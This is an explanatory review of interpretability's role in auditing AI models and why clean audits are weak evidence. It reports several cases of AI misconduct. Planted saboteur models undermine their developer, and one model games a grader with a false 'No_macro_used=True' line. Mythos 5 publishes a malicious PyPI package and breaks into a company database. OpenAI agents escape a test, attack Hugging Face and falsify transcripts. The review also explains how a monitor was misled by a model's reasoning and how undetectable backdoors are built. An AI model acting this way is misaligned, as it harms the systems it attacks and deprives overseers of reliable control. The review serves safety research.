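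An automated agent put the models through about 2,100 test conversations, and Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each innocent model. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Individual summaries almost always noted the sabotage by the other two, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

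This is good evidence that the audit, which relied on reading transcripts, can catch a model that sabotages its developer openly. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide from auditors or to recognise tests, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The innocent models behaved worse than the released Sonnet 4.5, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out than they would have been among normal models. But the saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch.

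Researchers can avoid planting behaviours by testing explanations of behaviour that a model already shows. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) does this with counterfactual experiments. If a tool suggests that a model refused a request because of one detail, researchers can change the detail and see whether the model still refuses. The tool's score depends on how much it helps another AI system predict such results. Researchers can therefore check explanations of natural behaviour against experimental results, but only for behaviour that somebody has already noticed.

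## Interpretability in the audits of released models

A company that audits its own model before release can't check its findings against a list of known flaws, because nobody deliberately planted whatever flaws the model may have. The auditors can use the model's internals to diagnose a behaviour they have already seen, to discover one they haven't, or to exclude one by showing that the model doesn't have it. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of such work, which include several convincing diagnoses and a few possible discoveries, but no exclusions.

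### A model that recognised its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into harmful actions. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the model took none of these actions, but wrote in more than 80% of the scenarios that it suspected a test. It might have behaved worse if it had thought the situations were real.

The researchers therefore looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this suspicion. Some came from simple comparisons, such as between a sentence introducing a fictional scenario and the same sentence introducing a real one. When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it began to misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour was 0% to 5% in most settings and 8% to 9% in the worst. Steering along random directions had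 neither effect, so the misbehaviour wasn't caused merely by disturbing the activations.

With no failures in 100 trials, the true rate could still have been as high as 3%, but the failure rate in the worst setting was well above that. That rate is probably a slight overestimate, because it was the highest of several. Even in that setting, the model did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%. Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and did not take the result as a sign of scheming.

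The steering experiment shows that the model's perfect record depended partly on its recognising the tests, which nobody could have learned from the record alone. It doesn't give the failure rate in real use, because steering may remove only some of the model's suspicion that it is being tested and may change other things too. The researchers also knew what to look for, since the model had been writing openly about its suspicions.

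### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built them from copies of the model they wanted to study:

1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers save its activation at one token in one layer.
2. A second copy, the verbaliser, receives this list of numbers in place of a token in its prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
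3. A third copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a new list of numbers.
4. The researchers measure the squared distance between the new list and the original one.
5. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce this error, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

They report the result as the share of variance explained:

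variance explained = 1 − (average error / average error from always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can lower this error without being readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the team first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be attending to in a passage. This step alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the descriptions kept the style of the summaries throughout later training. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary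 meaning.

The team also tested whether editing a description could change the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse and cheese, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the model's activation with the edited one had no effect. The descriptions therefore capture something the model uses, but not precisely enough to control the model reliably.

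### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to the new language long before the model switched to it, while references to other languages stayed near zero. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne".

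The model seemed fixated on slight cues, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples, with the prompt translated into English but the reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is strong evidence for their diagnosis, because the examples exist whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

In another case, a user asked the model to solve a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the team had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA descriptions, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. An attribution graph, which researchers had also used to trace how Claude adds 36 and 59, supported this. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature from before the tool call outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result.

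The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. The team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. That may be right, but the attribution graph supports only the account of where 491 came from, so the conclusion about intent depends on the descriptions alone.

Testers had noticed both behaviours in the model's outputs before they used an NLA. The closest thing to a discovery was how often the model recognised tests without saying so. In one scenario, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and could use this to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

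To measure this more widely, the team read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response, and flagged the response if any of the 50 indicated awareness of a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, and the full paper give these rates:

| Source of the responses | Flagged as aware of a test |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
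| A test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% |
| Ordinary use of Claude.ai | Under 1% |

The 4% was two of 50 conversations, both about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never expressed suspicion in writing.

Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed when it should. Steering the model towards or away from test awareness moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations tested. Making prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all eleven cases, though some of the differences were within the noise. But on the blackmail scenario, suspicion showed up in fewer responses when measured with the NLA than when measured by the model's own written statements.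 Fifty tokens are a small sample of a long response, and even NLA descriptions taken right beside an open statement of suspicion often omitted it.

The percentages are therefore better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often the model thinks it is being tested. A developer can still learn from them that some tests look artificial to the model, even when it doesn't write that they do. Finding out whether the model would have acted differently takes an experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5.

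Motives are harder to corroborate than language switches. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a training task that prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead the grader. That is plausible, but the false line was already visible in the script.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a similar motive in Opus 4.6 by asking it for an odd number while a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. This is good causal evidence for the motive in that case, although the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and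 did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface.

### How often NLAs find the answer, and how they go wrong

NLAs also did better than other tools on a benchmark with a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the auditing game in which a target model exploits the biases of reward models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. Without access to the target's training data, the auditor found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in under 3% without one. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

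In a typical success, the auditor noticed something odd in conversation, such as chocolate in a recipe that didn't need it, and then read a description that linked it to known biases in reward models. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found, so it mainly helped to explain them, which is again diagnosis.

Two details make the result less general. When an NLA read a layer two thirds of the way through the model, instead of just before the middle, its explanations mentioned particular biases but not the motive behind them. The team had also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit to evidence from a model's internals. The change was reasonable because the old rule favoured evidence from training data, but the new scores aren't comparable with those from earlier versions of the game. If an auditor fails in at least 85% of runs, its failure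 to find a hidden motive doesn't rule one out.

NLA descriptions also contain false statements. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Another, of a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage didn't mention. Such errors were common and didn't become rarer during training. General claims about a passage's subject were true more often than specific ones, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. True claims also tended to matter more to the reconstruction, but the tendency was too noisy to determine whether any single claim was true.

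All of these checks concern claims about the text the model had read, which can be checked against that text, but there is no similar record of what the model intends. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might infer a likely motive that the original model never represented. Anthropic's auditors therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. They also have to choose which passages to examine, because an NLA generates hundreds of tokens per activation and is impractical on more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript.

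### Investigating unauthorised actions

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

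Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet it was using was a simulation. Anthropic's investigators wanted to know whether it believed this, and most of their best evidence came from behavioural experiments. They showed each result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. The investigators also replayed the moment when it committed to uploading the package, with added evidence that the system was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it was just as likely to go ahead. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading by that route.

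Anthropic concluded that two results from Mythos 5's internals "weakly" suggest hidden doubts about whether its environment was simulated, but are inconclusive on their own. At 234 points where the model wrote that the environment was simulated, 44 of the NLA readings (19%) indicated that it was real. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words such as "probably" scored high at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched set.

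That caution seems right, because there is no matched set to compare the 19% with, and the verbaliser also starts out as a version of Claude. If copies of Mythos 5 could tell that most of the evidence was real, the verbaliser might have made the same judgement from an activation about, for example, a payment page. The investigators also found signs of rationalisation in 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions, with descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing such a justification, so the description may only describe the text.

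Another incident, involving an unreleased research model, allowed a better comparison. In 210 answers, the model wrote that it would not attack a real target but then carried on with its task. The NLA descriptions showed a stable sign of rationalisation in ten of these answers, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is based on only ten answers.

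Anthropic says it trusts the models' written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience in interpreting them. But written reasoning can mislead. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident because references to a simulation in the model's reasoning led it to classify them as harmless. When investigators gave the monitor only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. This supports monitoring evidence other than a model's own account, but in this case that evidence didn't have to come from activations.

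Interpretability also played no part in finding the incidents. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in transcripts that search had missed. The fourth involved an early version of Opus 4.6, whose pre-release audit used NLAs. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The NLA results are therefore a tentative diagnosis of behaviour that other methods had found.

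### Evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied on about 1,300 transcripts, on the agents' written reasoning, and on a message board the agents had used. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

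Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them in either. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Someone may have examined the model's internals, but there is no public evidence of it.

Findings about Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra made Lindsey's team worry about relying on written reasoning. These findings came from studying what the models write and which problems they solve, so they are reasons to want evidence from inside a model but are not such evidence themselves.

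Google DeepMind's interpretability team has been cautious about using such methods on agents. In December 2025, it wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models working through long tasks. Henry also quotes Nanda, who leads the team, as arguing that interpretability can still be useful as one of several layers of defence, as long as its mistakes differ from those of the other layers.

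### The safety argument in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a structured argument that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. The argument has eight main claims, and none of them is directly about a model's internals. The claims below show what different parts of it depend on:

| Claim | Kind of support |
|---|---|
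| 1. Strong covert capabilities are unlikely | What the models are able to do |
| 3.1. Hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely, given earlier models | Track record |
| 3.2. It is somewhat unlikely, given experience with adversarially designed training | Training experiments |
| 3.3. It is somewhat unlikely to have come from these models' own training | Training history |
| 3.4. It is unlikely, given the alignment assessment | Audits of the finished models |
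| 5 and 6. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm even from a misaligned model | Monitoring, sandboxing, code review and similar measures |

The other claims cover the expected harm from known misalignment and from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, whether the report considers the right threats, and the risk that someone deliberately misaligns a model.

Interpretability is most relevant to claim 3.4, since Anthropic uses it alongside behavioural tests in its alignment assessments. Claims 3.1 to 3.4 together support the conclusion that this kind of misalignment is "very unlikely", which is a stronger conclusion than any of them supports alone. Interpretability is therefore part of one of the four arguments for that conclusion, and if all the interpretability results turned out to be wrong, the case would be weaker but most of it would remain.

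An earlier Anthropic risk report from 2026 gave interpretability a similarly small role. It claimed that the model could not have undermined its own alignment assessment. The evidence for this included "exploratory interpretability investigations", the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, tests of its ability to sabotage work, and exercises with deliberately misaligned models.

The August report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in hard-to-find contexts. NLAs help to detect test recognition because they can reveal suspicions that a model doesn't write down, but they are much less help with misalignment in hard-to-find contexts, since they can describe only activations from inputs that the auditors have run.

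Anthropic changed its overall risk rating because of its models' behavior. In June, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) described alignment risk as "very low". In August, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

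### The 2027 goal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had hoped for much more. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer term, he hoped for a "brain scan" that would very probably find tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses to attack, and many other faults. He was confident that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, but worried that AI might advance too quickly for that to be soon enough.

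By December 2026, Anthropic was running monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey wrote that the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This standard differs from Amodei's goal of detecting most problems, since a monitor could meet that goal and still miss too many problems to be the main safeguard. But Amodei's goal requires finding problems that nobody has thought to look for, and in published results NLAs fall far short of finding most of them. The results are strongest when auditors already have a strange behaviour to explain.

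The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring as a whole. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new, with limits that researchers don't understand well.

Anthropic replayed three of the 2026 incidents through several of its monitors. Its cyber classifiers would have stopped all three, partly because the instructions described a cyberattack exercise. A classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code would have denied 66% of the actions in the PyPI incident, 55% in another and 7% in the third. The comparison didn't include a monitor that translates activations into text, so it doesn't show whether one would have raised an alert before Mythos 5 uploaded its package.

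## Why finding nothing wrong is weak evidence of safety

Auditors most want to be able to say that a model has no dangerous hidden behaviour. Interpretability seems to offer a direct way to establish this, by listing every feature or mechanism in the model and checking that none is dangerous. Researchers sometimes call this enumerative safety. If it worked, nobody would have to guess which inputs might bring out bad behaviour.

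### Listing every part

The strategy needs a complete list, correct labels and an understanding of how the parts work together.

A complete list is the easiest of these to get, because listing neurons and attention heads avoids the gaps in a dictionary of features. But it is only a list of parts, and one mechanism may use thousands of them.

Labels for a network's parts are less reliable. If an auditor reads 100 randomly chosen passages that activate a neuron and finds the same meaning in all of them, up to about 3% of the neuron's activations could still mean something else, and a rare trigger might be among them. If the labels for ten million parts are 99.9% accurate, 10,000 are wrong. Even a correct label may not show whether a part is dangerous, since a model needs some representation of deception to recognise a fraudulent email.

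Researchers know least about how the parts combine, and a small logic formula shows why this matters. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give an example that Thomas Read found. Take four inputs, each 0 or 1, and a formula that should output 1 only when the last two are both 1. Read's version is

(((x1 or (x4 and x2)) and x2) or (x4 and x3)) and x3

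The formula is wrong only when the first three of its four inputs are 1 and the last is 0, where it outputs 1 instead of 0. The same pattern works for any number of inputs, so with 100 of them the formula is wrong in one case out of 2^100, or about 10^30.

An auditor who checked the steps one by one would find nothing suspicious, because each step combines two values, and every combination of those values occurs at least an eighth of the time on random inputs. The auditor would see the fault clearly only after rewriting the formula as "(x1 and x2 and x3) or (x3 and x4)", which has a part that shouldn't be there.

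A model could deceive people without a mechanism specifically for deception. If it is good at getting around obstacles, and its developers' oversight is an obstacle to its task, those general skills may be enough to deceive them.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Even a very good auditor would miss some hidden behaviours. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the company can do this in two ways.

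One method works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component that overrides the classifier's answer when part of the application is a valid signature of the rest. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier and the original differ, even with access to the weights. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, the method doesn't hide the added component, so someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check.

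The other way holds even against someone who reads the weights, but it applies to a much narrower kind of network. The network has one hidden layer, whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed while training sets the output weights. Each hidden neuron computes

cos(2π(g·x + b))

where x is the application written as a list of numbers, g is the neuron's list of random weights, and g·x is the weighted sum. The network approves the loan if a weighted sum of these cosines is positive.

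The company trains the network exactly as the bank asked, on the bank's data, and cheats only when it picks the random numbers. It chooses a secret list of numbers, s, and picks each g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an application then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. If the total was −0.7, it becomes about 0.7, and the bank approves a loan it would have refused.

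To anyone who doesn't know s, these weights look like random numbers. Telling them apart from honestly generated weights is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems have no efficient solution and have built post-quantum cryptography on them. If they are right, an auditor with the weights, the training data and even the random numbers has no efficient test that does noticeably better than guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. It relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data (the sparse PCA problem).

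Companies don't build chatbots this way, because training changes all of a chatbot's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether the hidden version would survive further training. MIT course slides describe another construction with no hard limit on the number of layers, but the network still needs a random first layer that compresses its input.

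The bank may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company used them. It could also run several copies of each application through the model, each with different noise added, and average the answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe a newer approach called oblivious defence, which uses known structure in the data to correct a model's answers whether or not it has a backdoor. So far, researchers have efficient versions only for fairly simple functions, such as those close to linear.

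### When a defender can win

Christiano and colleagues gave the defender an easier job, which is to judge whether one particular input activates a backdoor. They defined it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function from some class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and decides how likely each input is.
2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the first on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
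4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could do no better than guess.

With unlimited computing time, a defender can detect when any sufficiently rare backdoor has altered an answer. The defender relearns the function many times from small samples of its own answers. Most samples contain no altered answers, so most of the relearned copies behave like the honest function, and the defender compares their majority vote with the suspect answer. The chance of error is at most about 15 × ε × VC. Here ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, and VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs on which the function class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If VC is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input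 in a million, that chance is at most about 1.5%. This result rests on no unproved assumption, but the method takes exponential time.

With realistic computing time, the defender can still protect any efficiently learnable class of functions. But it cannot protect the class of all logic circuits of moderate size if one-way functions and a strong kind of obfuscator both exist. This obfuscator would scramble programs so that nobody could tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it had started from.

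Decision trees are a more hopeful case, because the defender can detect a backdoor by looking at the mechanism. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input. If the inputs are random bits and the tree has 1,000 end points, at most about one input in a million (1,000/2^30) reaches an end point 30 or more tests deep. But a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series of tests to single them out. The defender therefore counts the tests the tree applies to the suspicious input and flags it if there are too many. This takes one run of the tree, which is much less computation than relearning it. Christiano and colleagues hope that a similar defence could find the mechanism by which a model detects that it is no longer in training, but they know of few examples.

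### How hard it is to find a circuit

Most automatic tools search for a small set of neurons responsible for a behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how the computation required for this search grows with the size of the network. It studies networks made only of layers of neurons, without attention.

Finding a circuit of at most u neurons that, on its own, gives the same answer as the whole network on one input is NP-complete. This means that a method for solving it whose running time grows only as a polynomial would give one for every problem in the large class NP, and nearly all computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every input. Using shallower networks doesn't help in general, and neither does accepting a circuit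 that is only close to the smallest. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer is also NP-complete.

Some narrower questions are easy. A computer can quickly find neurons that respond to one given set of inputs and not to another. It can also quickly find a working circuit that contains at least one neuron known to be essential, if the circuit may also include any number of useless ones. Adolfi and colleagues think popular tools mostly find circuits of this kind. If an auditor already has 20 suspicious neurons, checking whether removing any combination of them changes an answer takes about a million runs (2^20), however large the rest of the network is.

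An auditor would need the open-ended searches to rule something out. If an automatic tool finds no small harmful circuit, there may be none, or the tool may have taken a shortcut that missed it. These are worst-case results, so real networks could be easier to search, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

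In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to which the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. As Aaronson (2026) reported, the new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps for n variables, which is less than exponential but still more than any polynomial. Whether P equals NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time solution, is still an open question. The results above are almost unaffected:

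| Result | What it assumes | Affected? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor | One-way functions exist | No |
| Backdoor hidden in the weights, cosine network | Certain lattice problems have no polynomial-time solution | No |
| Backdoor hidden in the weights, ReLU network | Sparse PCA has no polynomial-time solution in typical cases | No |
| Defence with unlimited time | Nothing unproved | No |
| No efficient defence for logic circuits | One-way functions and strong obfuscators exist | No |
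| Finding small circuits takes more than polynomial time | P does not equal NP | No |
| Finding small circuits stays hard in shallow networks | A separate conjecture, that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] differ | Indirectly |

The conjecture in the last row followed from ETH, so there is now one less reason to believe it, but nobody has refuted it.

The new algorithm is also of no practical use to an auditor. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on any problem with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

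### Ordinary training is not an adversary

One reply to all of these theorems is that they concern worst cases. The company in Goldwasser's paper chose its random numbers to defeat an auditor, but ordinary training selects weights for low loss or high reward. Christiano and colleagues agree that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated functions. The theorems therefore don't show that today's models are impossible to audit.

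The reply is less reassuring about future models. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes deceptive alignment as a system behaving well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a stand-in for this, and they find it much more plausible that training would obfuscate a model in an informal sense. Developers can also train a model so that its internals look normal to a given detector.

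The analogy is also imperfect in ways that could help either side. In the game, the attacker's method must work for a random trigger. A deceptive model would respond to whatever cues its training had made useful, so a defence that relies on random triggers might fail. But developers, unlike the defender in the game, have the training data and can save copies of the model throughout training. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender with the original secret key could easily detect the trigger in their obfuscated example, and they hope a full record of training might help similarly.

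### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) reaches a pessimistic conclusion without assuming an adversary. It criticises Nanda's earlier view that looking inside an AI is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He had reasoned that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but that its internal processes would be much harder to fake.

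Nanda accepts the first half of this but thinks interpretability has equally deep problems. Its tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to measure how much. Models also seem to contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the cleaner structure, but he isn't sure. He also doesn't know whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule deception out.

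By "highly reliable" he means roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He is mainly concerned with superintelligent systems, and he doesn't expect black-box methods to meet that standard for them either. He makes an exception for breakthroughs by large numbers of AI researchers, because he doesn't feel able to predict their effect.

Nanda still wants the research to continue. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't. Researchers can use it to find possible explanations of strange behaviour, which they can then check with other methods. Probes that take little compute can also serve as a first layer of defence that triggers more demanding tests.

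One reader of Nanda's post answered that someone who understood 99.9% of a model wouldn't need to prove anything about the rest, because they could run only the part they understood. Another reader replied that no published explanation covers more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it describes. Nanda added that the idea might work under a future, stricter standard of understanding, but that harmless-looking pieces could still combine into something harmful, as they do in Read's formula. He mainly doubted whether anyone could reach 99.9%.

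Another reader thought Nanda was too generous to black-box methods. Companies put much more training into making their products sound friendly than researchers put into the models they use to test auditing methods. Outputs may therefore be less trustworthy in real products than in experiments, which would make internal evidence relatively more valuable. Nanda agreed in principle but thought some black-box methods could still work despite such training.

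A third reader questioned the use Nanda was most hopeful about, arguing that even if researchers found a deceptive model by looking inside it, they might not be able to convince anyone else without an example of bad behaviour. This worry is fair if the evidence is a description of the model's motives, but less so if researchers can show that the model visibly misbehaves when they change an activation.

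### What a clean audit is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a clean audit should change someone's mind. Let d again be the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Then

odds of a problem after a clean audit = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Suppose that f is 1%. A tool that finds half of real problems roughly halves the odds, and one that finds 95% divides them by about 20:

| Chance of a problem before the audit | After a clean audit, if the tool finds 50% | After a clean audit, if the tool finds 95% |
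|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 0.56% |
| 1% | 0.51% | 0.05% |

An alarm is much more informative than a clean result. If the chance of a problem starts at 10%, an alarm from the weaker tool raises it to 85%, while a clean result lowers it only to 5.3%. A mediocre tool can therefore be good at demonstrating misalignment and poor at ruling it out. Without the training data, Anthropic's auditors found a planted motive in at most 15% of runs. A clean result from a tool with that detection rate would lower the chance of a problem from 10% only to about 8.7%.

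Adding a second tool helps if it makes different mistakes. Clean results from two independent tools that each find half of all problems would lower a 10% chance of a problem to 2.7%. If both tools miss exactly the same problems, the second clean result adds nothing and the chance stays at 5.3%.

In a real audit, nobody knows d, the probability that the tool finds a problem if there is one. An auditor might think d is equally likely to be 95% or 10%, because the model could have a kind of problem that the tool's developers never tested for. A clean result then lowers a 10% prior probability of a problem to 5.1%, only slightly lower than if the tool were known to find half of all problems.

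Measuring d precisely enough would take many tests. For one clean audit to lower the probability of a problem from 10% to one in 10,000, the tool would have to find about 99.9% of problems. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing it on about 3,400 independent planted problems without a miss. Finding the planted behaviour in all 56 AuditBench models would show only that the tool finds at least about 95% of similar problems, even if the models counted as independent tests.
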